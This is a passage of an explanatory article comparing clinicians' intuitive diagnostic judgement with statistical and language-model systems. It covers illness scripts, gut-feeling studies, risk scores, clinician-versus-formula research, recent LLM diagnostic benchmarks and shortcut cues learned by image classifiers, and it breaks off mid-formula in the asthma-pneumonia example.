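# The gap between statistical AI reasoning and clinicians' intuition

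## Clinical intuition and statistical models: how each reaches a judgement

Clinical intuition is a fast judgement about a patient that comes from recognising a pattern learned through experience, often before the clinician can give reasons. A statistical model is a program that answers using patterns fitted to data. Those used in medicine include image classifiers, which label findings on a scan; risk scores, which turn a set of measurements into a probability; and language models, which answer in prose. A clinician who consults a model has both their own judgement of the patient and the model's, and much of the trouble clinicians have with models comes from interpreting the model's answer as if a colleague had reached it.

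Diagnostic errors are common enough to make help attractive. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites an estimated error rate of about 5% in US outpatient care, affecting some 12 million adults a year, and a later estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people there annually. But using an accurate model does not automatically make a clinician more accurate. Newer systems supply an interpretation, whereas a laboratory analyser supplies a number for the clinician to interpret. Clinicians may then show automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Hospitals usually guard against model errors by having a clinician review the output, but AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that this assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, and people are not always either.

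### What the clinician does

Suppose a 74-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department short of breath. She sits upright, speaks in half sentences and has swollen ankles. The doctor forms an impression of her before anyone draws blood. *Mental model for information processing and decision-making in emergency care* (2022) describes staff who formed a first assumption within seconds, unconsciously and on little evidence. One participant said of a patient, "he breathes fast…I can tell he is having some serious problem", and was already thinking about a defibrillator while fitting an oxygen mask.

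On the leading account, those seconds depend on illness scripts, which are a clinician's stored pictures of how diseases typically present, in whom, and how they develop. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, divide a script into the conditions that favour the disease, the fault in the body, and the resulting symptoms and signs. For acute heart failure, these might be a past heart attack, a heart too weak to keep fluid from backing up into the lungs, and breathlessness that worsens on lying flat. Early cues activate the script, generally without the doctor noticing, and it then shapes what the doctor expects to find.

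Lubarsky and colleagues use migraine as an example. Severe, pulsating pain and a dislike of light fit the migraine script well, so a doctor who hears of them may assume, without asking, that sleep relieves the headache. An unexpected fever brings to mind a competing script, brain abscess, and the doctor has to slow down, gather more information and weigh the two. In the breathless woman, one swollen calf instead of two swollen ankles might have the same effect, because it suggests a clot that has travelled to the lungs (a pulmonary embolism).

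Psychologists describe this change of pace with dual-process theory. System 1 is fast, automatic and largely unconscious, while System 2 is slow and deliberate, as when a doctor lists hypotheses and tests them. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023) notes that "system" here refers to strategies and habits of thought, not necessarily to parts of the brain. Given the right conditions for learning, System 1 can produce highly accurate decisions from little information. Sánchez finds that the research does not support blaming diagnostic errors on System 1 and prescribing more deliberation. Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and thinking slowly will not help a doctor identify a rare cause of breathlessness if they have no script for it. Training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

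Sometimes recognition produces only unease, not a diagnosis. Family doctors call this a gut feeling. In *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice*, Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues (2009) sought to define the term by putting draft statements to 27 Dutch and Belgian general practitioners (GPs) and former GPs over four rounds and keeping those that at least 70% endorsed. The panel agreed on two feelings. A sense of alarm is an uneasy feeling that something is wrong although the doctor has found no specific indication, and it prompts the doctor to form and weigh hypotheses that might involve a serious outcome. A sense of reassurance is a secure feeling about the patient's management and course, even without a certain diagnosis.

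*The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* (2009) reports on the focus groups that preceded the panel. GPs in these groups often felt the alarm physically, in the abdomen or the heart. They linked gut feelings to certainty about what to do, not to particular diseases. For example, a GP can feel equally reassured sending one patient with chest pain home and another to hospital.

Researchers can test the accuracy of a gut feeling as they would a blood test. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, had 155 Spanish GPs record their gut feeling after each consultation, then searched the patients' records two months later. Of 1,385 patients with usable follow-up, 64 (4.6%) had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. This percentage is the base rate, which is how common a condition is in the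 patient's group before anyone considers a test or a model output. The sensitivity of a feeling of alarm, meaning the share of people with a serious disease whom it flagged, was 59%, or about 38 of the 64. Its specificity, the share of people without such a disease whom it left unflagged, was 79%. Because most patients had no serious disease, the other 21% amounted to some 270 false alarms, and only about 12% of all alarms preceded a serious diagnosis. Even 12% may be too high, because the GPs investigated more after an alarm (62% of those patients had laboratory tests within six months, against 41% after reassurance), so some alarms may have led to the diagnoses that confirmed them.

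Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues cite work by Barais and colleagues on patients with breathlessness or chest pain, in whom a GP's alarm raised the probability of a life-threatening disease from 20% to 35% and reassurance lowered it to 12%. The alarm multiplied the odds by about two, compared with nearly three in the Spanish study. But because the base rate was so much higher, patients who alarmed their GP were almost three times as likely to be seriously ill as those who did so in the Spanish study.

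### What a fitted model does

When the woman's blood results arrive, the doctor enters them into CoDE-HF, a risk score for acute heart failure. *Machine learning to optimize the diagnostic performance of natriuretic peptides* (2026) lists its ten inputs: age, heart rate, blood pressure, body mass index, haemoglobin, kidney function, peripheral oedema (swelling, usually of the legs), chronic lung disease, coronary heart disease, and NT-proBNP, a fragment of a hormone that the heart releases under strain. The score ranges from 0 to 100 and corresponds to the patient's probability of acute heart failure.

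The developers arrived at the formula by training, which starts from labelled cases: past patients for whom both the inputs and the eventual diagnosis are on record. Their method, gradient boosting, builds a small decision tree (a few branching questions, such as whether NT-proBNP exceeds a certain level), measures the errors that remain, fits another tree to those errors, and repeats. For a patient with inputs x, each tree contributes a number f(x). The program adds up the contributions of all M trees and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

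p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)))

Each new tree has to reduce the total penalty over the labelled cases. If p is the predicted probability of disease, the usual penalty is −log p for a patient who had the disease and −log(1 − p) for one who did not. For a patient who had heart failure, the penalty is 0.11 if the predicted probability was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The penalty does not measure whether a tree's questions make medical sense.

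A simple statistical model can perform as well as a more complex one. In *Development and validation of a decision support tool* (2022), boosted trees did no better than a more traditional regression model, with areas under the curve of 0.925 and 0.931 respectively. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The developers preferred the trees because they return a score even when some inputs are missing.

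A probability becomes an alert only when someone picks a threshold. *Machine learning to optimize use of natriuretic peptides* (2025) gives two thresholds for a version of CoDE-HF that uses BNP, a closely related blood test, in patients with no previous heart failure. Of the patients who scored below 5.4, 98.5% did not have acute heart failure. Of those who scored 58 or higher, 78.6% did, and the specificity at that threshold was 90%. About 30% of patients fall into each group, and the other 40% or so score in between, where the condition is neither ruled in nor ruled out. If the woman scores 62, she belongs to a group in which roughly one patient in five did not have acute heart failure.

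That one-in-five rate applies only to a similar mix of patients. The published figures imply that about a third of the patients studied had acute heart failure. In a clinic where one in twenty had it, little more than a quarter of the people flagged at the same threshold would have the condition, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted event happens. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 in 100 patients who score near 30 have heart failure. Calibration is separate from ranking patients correctly. Halving every score would leave the ranking, and therefore the area under the curve, unchanged, but it would ruin the calibration.

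An image classifier works the same way, but it uses pixels instead of the ten measurements and a neural network, often with millions of adjustable numbers, instead of the trees. Nobody has to choose the cues beforehand.

A language model also contains a fitted function, but this one returns a probability for each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs again, so a paragraph about breathlessness may take a hundred steps or more. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, in which the label for each passage is the token that came next. They then adjust it further, for instance with people's ratings of its answers. Many models now also generate a chain of thought, a step-by-step text before the final answer, in the same way. If the model writes that heart failure is "80% likely",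 the 80 is generated text too, and someone has to test its calibration separately.

Sánchez lists giving the same output for the same input as one of the properties of algorithmic decision support. That holds for CoDE-HF, but a language model that picks its tokens partly at random can answer the same question differently on a second run. Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, points to further limits. Clinical models usually stay fixed after training, so missing an embolism in one patient does not change how the model assesses the next. A language model also works only with the text that fits into its context window, and when a conversation exceeds the window, the earliest parts drop out.

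### Why a printout of the model does not explain it

A cardiologist who printed every tree in CoDE-HF could follow each question and check each sum, but would not find the kind of reason that doctors write in a patient's notes. Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, gave the clearest early statement of this difficulty in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), an article about why machine-learning systems are opaque.

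Burrell described three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state does not want to disclose how its system works. Disclosure or an independent auditor would address this. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code, and education would address it. The third would remain after all of these remedies. It arises from a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables at once and human-scale reasoning, which works through meanings. In Burrell's spam filter example, a person recognises a fraudulent e-mail by its genre, such as the stranger with a fortune to move out of the country. The filter adds up weights for individual words, and a list of the most heavily weighted words does not convey that story.

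The same mismatch appears at the bedside. "She stopped taking her water tablets and her lungs have filled up" gives a cause and suggests what to do next. CoDE-HF represents the woman as ten values, and an image classifier may represent her as a million or more. Size alone is enough to create the problem. Working memory holds only about four or five items at a time, as Greengrass notes. Anyone can follow a decision tree with four questions, but no one can grasp a thousand such trees at once.

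### A few good cues, or everything in the data

Lana Tikhomirov, Carolyn Semmler and colleagues examined the difference from the clinician's side in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024. According to the University of Adelaide's *Bridging the chasm between technology and clinicians* (2024), they consider cue utilisation central to expertise, meaning that clinicians learn from experience which features of a scene deserve attention and can then pick out the essentials quickly and accurately. For example, the brightness of a nodule on a mammogram may point to a specific type of tumour, and symptoms listed on the request form may change how readily a radiologist notices a finding.

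*Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a trade-press summary of an article by Tikhomirov and colleagues, describes clinicians as "ecologically bounded" and models as "dataset-bounded". Clinicians have limited time, attention and memory, so they rely on a few cues that are valid where they work and settle for a decision that is good enough, which can be as effective as a far more elaborate one. A deep-learning model doesn't have those limits and uses any feature that correlates with the labels, including shortcuts, which are cues with no stable link to the disease. Tikhomirov and colleagues add that clinicians can question what they have been taught, a habit the researchers call epistemic humility, while a model cannot question its dataset.

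This is an argument from cognitive science, not an experiment, and it makes clinicians' intuition look a little better than it is. Illness scripts come largely from the patients a doctor happens to have seen, who are also a small dataset. The summary's further claim that AI cannot disregard irrelevant cues is too strong, because fitting a model tends to give little weight to features that don't help predict the labels. But fitting alone cannot separate a feature that predicts the labels because of the disease from one that predicts them because of how a hospital collected its data. AHRQ warns that models can encode and even amplify such spurious patterns. CoDE-HF has some protection, and much more than an image classifier, because its ten inputs are all familiar clinical measurements.

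### Recognition on both sides

The popular contrast between machine logic and human feeling misdescribes statistical models. CoDE-HF returns what tended to be true of patients with similar values, rather than deducing heart failure from principles of physiology. Tremblay (2026), in *Shared Minds*, a review of 363 articles, argues that human and artificial cognition are both opaque and both rely more on statistical processing, association and approximation than on perfect logic. This comparison is very general, and two processes that fit it can still work quite differently.

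Gut feelings can accompany analytical thinking. Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues gave GPs a questionnaire on thinking styles, and those who engaged more in analytical thinking reported a sense of alarm more often. Faith in intuition made no detectable difference. *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (2024) tracked clinicians' eye movements because clinicians are not fully aware of their own reasoning steps. A doctor who explains a hunch afterwards may therefore be reconstructing the reasoning behind it.

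The first difference that matters at the bedside is the information available to the doctor and the model. The doctor can see the woman's posture, hear her half sentences, and perhaps learn from her daughter that she was fine yesterday. CoDE-HF has no input for any of this, though a language model could use the daughter's remark if somebody typed it in. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients, one declining and one recovering, whose measurements are the same at one moment. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, although the recovering patient is ready to go home and the declining one will soon need critical care.

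Models and doctors also learn from different feedback. A model ordinarily learns from labelled cases that all carry the same weight, while a doctor learns from patients' outcomes, if they hear of them, and a single outcome can have a large effect. In *I Can't Find Anything Wrong* (2014), family doctors who had suspected a pulmonary embolism explained why they referred the patient. Their main reasons included an embolism they had once missed, a sudden change in the patient, the lack of signs pointing to anything else, and a sense of alarm. They had not used a decision rule. By contrast, one missed case would barely change CoDE-HF, which is based on data from more than 10,000 patients.

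However, the labels sometimes depend on clinicians' judgement. The current definition of sepsis in children requires a suspected infection, and Sokol and colleagues report that in practice this means a physician ordered a microbiological test. A model trained on such labels partly predicts when doctors will suspect an infection.

Finally, doctors and statistical models go wrong in different ways. Doctors tire, and they anchor on a first impression or stop looking too early. Sokol and colleagues call these last two faults the most prevalent, and they seem to be more common among experts. A risk score gives the same answer at any hour, but its accuracy can decline unnoticed when the patients or local practices change. Suppose the breathless woman has one swollen leg after all, and a clot in her lungs. A tired doctor who has settled on heart failure may never compare her calves. CoDE-HF has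 an input for peripheral oedema but none for which leg is swollen, so entering her swollen calf as oedema may well raise the score for heart failure.

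## When each kind of judgement can be relied on

Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas long before hospitals had image classifiers, and the formulas were usually more accurate. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas had forecast the same outcomes, such as academic success, reoffending and violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas did better in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

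Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

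Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, with a weight for each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used only that clinician's own weights but applied them the same way every time, whereas people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice.

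### The broken leg

Meehl thought people should sometimes overrule a formula. He imagined one that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would disregard the formula, because broken legs are too rare for it to have an input for them, and this one almost rules out the trip.

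A medical equivalent would be a call from the laboratory to say that the breathless woman's blood sample came from another patient. Her CoDE-HF score of 62 would then be based on someone else's NT-proBNP, and the doctor should discard the score. A hip operation two weeks earlier would be a weaker reason to discard it. The operation makes a clot in the lungs more likely, and CoDE-HF doesn't take it into account, but plenty of people who have had a hip operation are breathless because of heart failure.

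Most of the exceptions that tempt a clinician to override a formula are probably more like the hip operation than the mislabelled tube. In *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their overrides introduce more errors than they correct. People therefore tend to use the broken-leg case to justify too many overrides.

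### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition served them well, such as commanders of firefighting crews, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his showing how intuition fails. When they set out to map their disagreements, they were surprised to find that they agreed on most things. Both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's proposal that skilled intuition is recognition.

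If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only when the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, even if nobody can name them, and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but with practice they get better at spotting favourable bets.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1993 study of nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did this. The researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, including some that no nursing or medical publication had described before. In a few cases, the cue was the reverse of what signals infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the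 findings, which were then used as the basis of a training programme. Infections in newborns evidently produce early signs, and a nurse who has been watching a baby for hours usually finds out soon afterwards whether the worry was justified.

An emergency doctor deciding which patients to test for a heart attack also has valid cues, but often doesn't learn the outcome. If a patient goes home untested and collapses three weeks later, another hospital may treat her, and the first doctor will remember the decision as sound. A negative test on a patient who never needed one teaches the doctor little either, because testing still feels prudent. A doctor could therefore make these decisions for twenty years without getting much better at them.

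Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients and made his predictions come true.

A clinician can therefore have excellent intuition for one task and poor intuition for another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. They cite an earlier review of professions that listed physicians and nurses as having genuine expertise in some activities but not in others.

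Clinicians cannot tell whether an intuition is reliable by how sure they feel. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet his feeling of knowing stayed as strong as before. Confidence often depends more on how well the pieces of information fit together than on how good they are. If the breathless woman's daughter mentions a heart problem, and the ambulance crew and the triage nurse both write it down, the doctor has three matching reports that all come from one remark. Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition by how regular the environment is and by the person's history of learning it.

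### Whom doctors test for heart attack

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained a statistical model to predict each patient's risk of a heart attack and compared its predictions with emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test.

A doctor who departs from the predicted risk may be right to do so, because the doctor may know something about the patient that is not in the model's data. For example, a patient whom the model rates as high-risk may look well and have an obvious pulled muscle. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to the patients afterwards. If doctors had left high-risk patients untested for good reasons that were missing from the data, those patients should have done well.

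Many patients with a predictably high risk went untested and then suffered serious events, including deaths. Doctors also tested patients with a predictably low risk, who did not benefit. Doctors test more readily on some shifts than on others, so a patient's chance of a test depends partly on when they arrive. Comparing patients across these shifts supported the same conclusions. Payment for each test or fear of lawsuits could explain too much testing, but neither readily explains too much and too little at once. That combination suggests that doctors misjudge who is at risk.

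Part of the explanation appears to be that doctors judge risk too simply and give too much weight to typical heart attack symptoms, especially chest pain. Relying on a few familiar cues is often efficient, but here it works poorly for patients whose heart attacks don't fit the illness script.

### How much a clinician's worry tells

Gut feelings carry information. In the study by Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues, a Spanish GP's alarm multiplied the odds that a patient had a serious disease by nearly three. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how many times more often a sign occurs in people with the disease than in people without it.

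In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, a study in Flemish primary care, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) looked at 3,369 children whose illness the clinician had assessed as not severe. Six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. Clinicians had nevertheless felt that something was wrong in 46 of the children, including two of these six. The likelihood ratio was 25.5, so the feeling raised a child's estimated risk of serious infection from about 0.2% to about 4%.

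That figure is very imprecise because it rests on only two true alarms (the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 82). It still makes sense that the ratio was higher than in Spain, because the Spanish GPs felt alarm in more than one consultation in five, while the Flemish clinicians felt it, against their own assessment, in about one in 70. The feeling mostly accompanied things clinicians could observe in the room, such as a drowsy child who did not laugh, abnormal breathing, or a parent who insisted that this illness was unlike any before.

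Neither study compared GPs' worry with a model, though. A GP may worry because of a fast pulse, which any risk score would already include. To show that worry is worth adding to a score, researchers have to show that it still predicts outcomes among patients with the same score.

### A test of what the clinician adds

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) sets out a way to do this. If two patients had identical X-rays and a physician could say which of them had a collapsed lung, the physician would have to be using something that is not in the X-ray. Because two X-rays are never identical, the test uses groups of patients whom a model, or a whole family of models, cannot distinguish.

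Suppose a hospital has a score for the risk that a patient will deteriorate, and that 100 patients all score 10%. As predicted, 10 of them deteriorate. Before anyone knew the outcomes, the ward's clinicians had recorded that 20 of the 100 worried them. The next step is to count what happened in each part of the group:

| | Patients | Deteriorated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician worried | 20 | 6 | 30% |
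| Clinician not worried | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Whole group | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The score can't have produced this difference, because it was the same for everyone. If the clinicians' worry were unrelated to the outcome, about two of the 20 worrying patients would have deteriorated, and chance would produce six or more less than one time in 100. The clinicians have noticed something the score doesn't capture, and the hospital could now predict a 30% risk of deterioration for the patients who worry them and 5% for the others.

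The general version replaces "the same score" with a weaker requirement. Let X be the data the model receives, Y the outcome (1 if the patient deteriorates, 0 if not) and F the family of models under consideration. A group of patients S is indistinguishable, to within a small margin α, if for every model f in F

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so the formula means that within the group, the predictions of every model in the family are at most weakly related to the outcome. Researchers divide all patients into such groups and calculate the covariance between the outcome and the clinician's judgement Ŷ in each one. If the covariance in a group is clearly above zero, the clinician's judgement adds information about the outcome that those models don't provide.

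Alur and colleagues proved how much a prediction can gain. The yardstick is the squared error, the average of (Y − prediction)². Within a group, a simple formula that uses only the clinician's judgement has a squared error lower than that of any model in F by at least

4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

In the example, α is zero and the covariance is 0.06 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.04, which guarantees an improvement of at least 0.0064. The actual improvement is 0.01, from 0.09 to 0.08. This is small even though the judgement separates patients with a sixfold difference in risk, so a useful judgement can be hard to detect in an average.

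A positive result does not show whether the clinician's advantage comes from side information, such as the patient's colour or a relative's remark, or from better use of the data that the model had.

### X-rays and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 500 chest X-rays, using eight image classifiers from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, and the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists and the classifiers performed about equally well. But in the 148 cases (29.6%) where all eight classifiers reported atelectasis, each radiologist's answers followed the correct answers more closely than any classifier's did.

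The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis and 42 did not. The classifiers flagged everyone, so they were right about all 106 and wrong about all 42. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, giving 107 correct answers to the classifiers' 106. Another of the three radiologists got fewer right than the classifiers did. The radiologists, unlike the classifiers, distinguished between patients, but relying on them would have meant missing some cases in exchange for fewer false alarms.

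The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so this experiment didn't test the value of information from the bedside. They picked up something in the image that the classifiers' yes-or-no answers left out. Some of it may have been in the probabilities behind those answers, and some may have come from habits of interpretation that the radiologists shared with the five colleagues who supplied the labels.

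*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), an emergency study by the same group, does involve doctors who had seen their patients. It covers 3,617 people who came to three hospitals with bleeding from the stomach or bowel. The standard risk score for such patients, Glasgow-Blatchford, runs from 0 to 23 and has nine inputs, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient fainted. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome: an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

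Judged as predictions, the doctors' decisions were cautious. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome. They admitted 99% of the people who needed admission but sent home only 24% of those who did not. The simple rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have admitted nearly as many of the people who needed it (98%) and sent home more of those who did not (33%).

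Yet the doctors' decisions did add information. The researchers first grouped patients whose nine inputs were identical, but this split 2,893 people into 669 groups, most with only a few patients. They then grouped patients by score, and at most scores the doctors' decisions still predicted who would do badly. Finally, they formed seven groups that no decision tree with up to three questions in a row could usefully divide further. Among 724 patients set aside for checking, the doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups.

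However, using those decisions in the prediction for every patient lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. As in the invented example, a judgement can separate patients well but barely change the average. A decision to admit is also a crude record of what a doctor thinks. When 86% of patients get the same decision, it hides most of the differences in how worried the doctor was, and some of those patients may have stayed in hospital because they lived alone.

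The doctors' judgement added most in one of the seven groups, which suggests asking for it selectively. A policy that left only that group to the doctor and automated the other 86% of decisions would have admitted 54% of the patients who did not need it, down from 77%. But it would have caught only 97.4% of the patients who did need admission, and the clinical consensus is that an automatic rule should catch at least 99%. Alur and colleagues therefore caution against using the policy on real patients.

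### Models and physicians in late 2026

Language models now diagnose written cases more accurately than physicians do. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison. This Harvard-led study tested OpenAI's o1 series, which generates a chain of thought before it answers. Most of the experiments used an early version, o1-preview. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one for 78% of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

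The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the information available at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists, almost always without being able to tell which came from the model. The figures show how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

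| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, where the least information was available, o1 was right about 51 patients, while the two physicians were right about 42 and 38. The gap narrowed as more information came in, and at admission it was no longer statistically significant. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it with stronger models, so o1's results probably understate what current models can do.

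The model's lead varied by task. It was not statistically significantly better than physicians at listing diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. The most quoted result, a median of 89% for o1-preview against 34% for physicians on questions about managing patients, may also exaggerate the difference. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd points out that the marking scheme awards points across 22 items and deducts none for excessive or wrong tests, so a long list earns more than a focused answer.

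Microsoft's test is closer to how a diagnosis unfolds. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turns 304 of the journal's cases into step-by-step encounters. The physician or AI system starts with little information and decides what to ask, which tests to order, and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and provides each finding on request. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has a language model simulate a panel of doctors who debate the next step.

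In the version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO scored 83% and generalist physicians scored 36%, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). The 2025 preprint had reported a fourfold advantage. The physicians had no reference materials in the preprint but could use textbooks and the internet in the later version, which probably explains part of the change. Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO also spent less on tests than the physicians and outperformed them on scenarios from a large database of emergency admissions.

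The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes these cases because they are unusual. A generalist may never have seen the disease and so may have no illness script for it. The main Microsoft comparison therefore tested physicians where Kahneman and Klein would expect intuition to be weakest. The physicians also worked alone, whereas a real doctor with a baffling patient would call a specialist. Because every patient in the set has a rare disease, the comparison cannot show how often a system would wrongly diagnose rare diseases in people with common ones.

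Both studies also left out contact with the patient. The two physicians in Boston read the same text as o1 and could not see how ill a patient looked or hear how distressed they were. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this. Using the same text allows a fair comparison of reasoning from a record, but it removes the side information that gave the doctors in the bleeding study something to add. Staff who had examined the patient wrote the record, so o1 did receive some of their impressions. Nobody tested whether the treating doctor's worry would have distinguished between patients whose records o1 assessed similarly.

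A model can be accurate on average but unreliable for some groups of patients. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, notes that the Boston study did not analyse which patients the model got wrong. The model's errors might be concentrated among older people, those who speak little English, or those whose illness presents unusually.

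The small study *Intelligence without intuition* (Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner, 2026) looked for intuition in the written reasoning of three language models. Five experienced physiotherapists rated the models' answers to five published cases of low-back pain, typically giving them 8 or 9 out of 10. Most of the differences the physiotherapists described between the models' reasoning and their own concerned intuition, but their scores for the quality of the reasoning showed no agreement with one another. Low-back pain may have too few dependable regularities for experts to converge on, in which case a departure from an expert's intuition is not clearly a fault.

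Microsoft's researchers next plan to test MAI-DxO on triage in emergency waiting rooms, with the Boston hospital that supplied the 76 records.

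## Cues that models use and clinicians do not

A model can diagnose a patient correctly from something that is not a sign of disease, such as a treatment visible on an X-ray. When air leaks into the chest and a lung collapses (a pneumothorax), doctors often put in a tube to drain the air. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that X-rays labelled as pneumothorax in a large public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) frequently show the tube.

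Suppose a training set contains 50 X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax, 40 of whom have a chest tube to treat it, and 50 X-rays of patients with neither. A classifier that detected only tubes would be right about 90 of the 100. Training favours any feature that helps to predict the label, and a tube is easier to detect than the faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung. But in an emergency department, where nobody has treated the patients yet, this classifier would miss every pneumothorax.

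Skin images contain similar shortcuts. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) gives the example of sticking plasters, which appear mostly beside harmless moles, so a classifier can learn to treat a plaster as evidence against cancer. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) mentions a skin cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' pen marks with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% when researchers tested it on outside data.

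While a model's answers are right, clinicians have little reason to suspect that it uses different cues from theirs. A radiologist who reports a pneumothorax has normally seen the edge of the lung, so clinicians may naturally assume that a classifier with the same answer detected the edge too. They may also not realise that nobody chose the model's cues. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024), a review of interview studies, summarises one with 20 doctors and nurses at a US hospital that used a model to detect sepsis. The staff did not understand how the model differed from conventional decision-support software, but they were generally willing to trust it.

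### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large US project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that those at high risk could be admitted and the others treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In one set of patients, the neural networks had an area under the curve of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a traditional method that gives each feature a single weight.

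Another system in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-person account, describes how the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care because of the danger, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in a later talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

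The rule was therefore a correct description of the records and a dangerous guide to admission. It answered the question "who does badly under present care?", whereas a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know who would do badly without that care. Suppose a share s of asthmatic patients receive intensive care, a share d₁ of patients die if they receive it, and a share d₀ die if they don't. The records then show

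risk under present care = s · d₁ + (1 − s) · d₀

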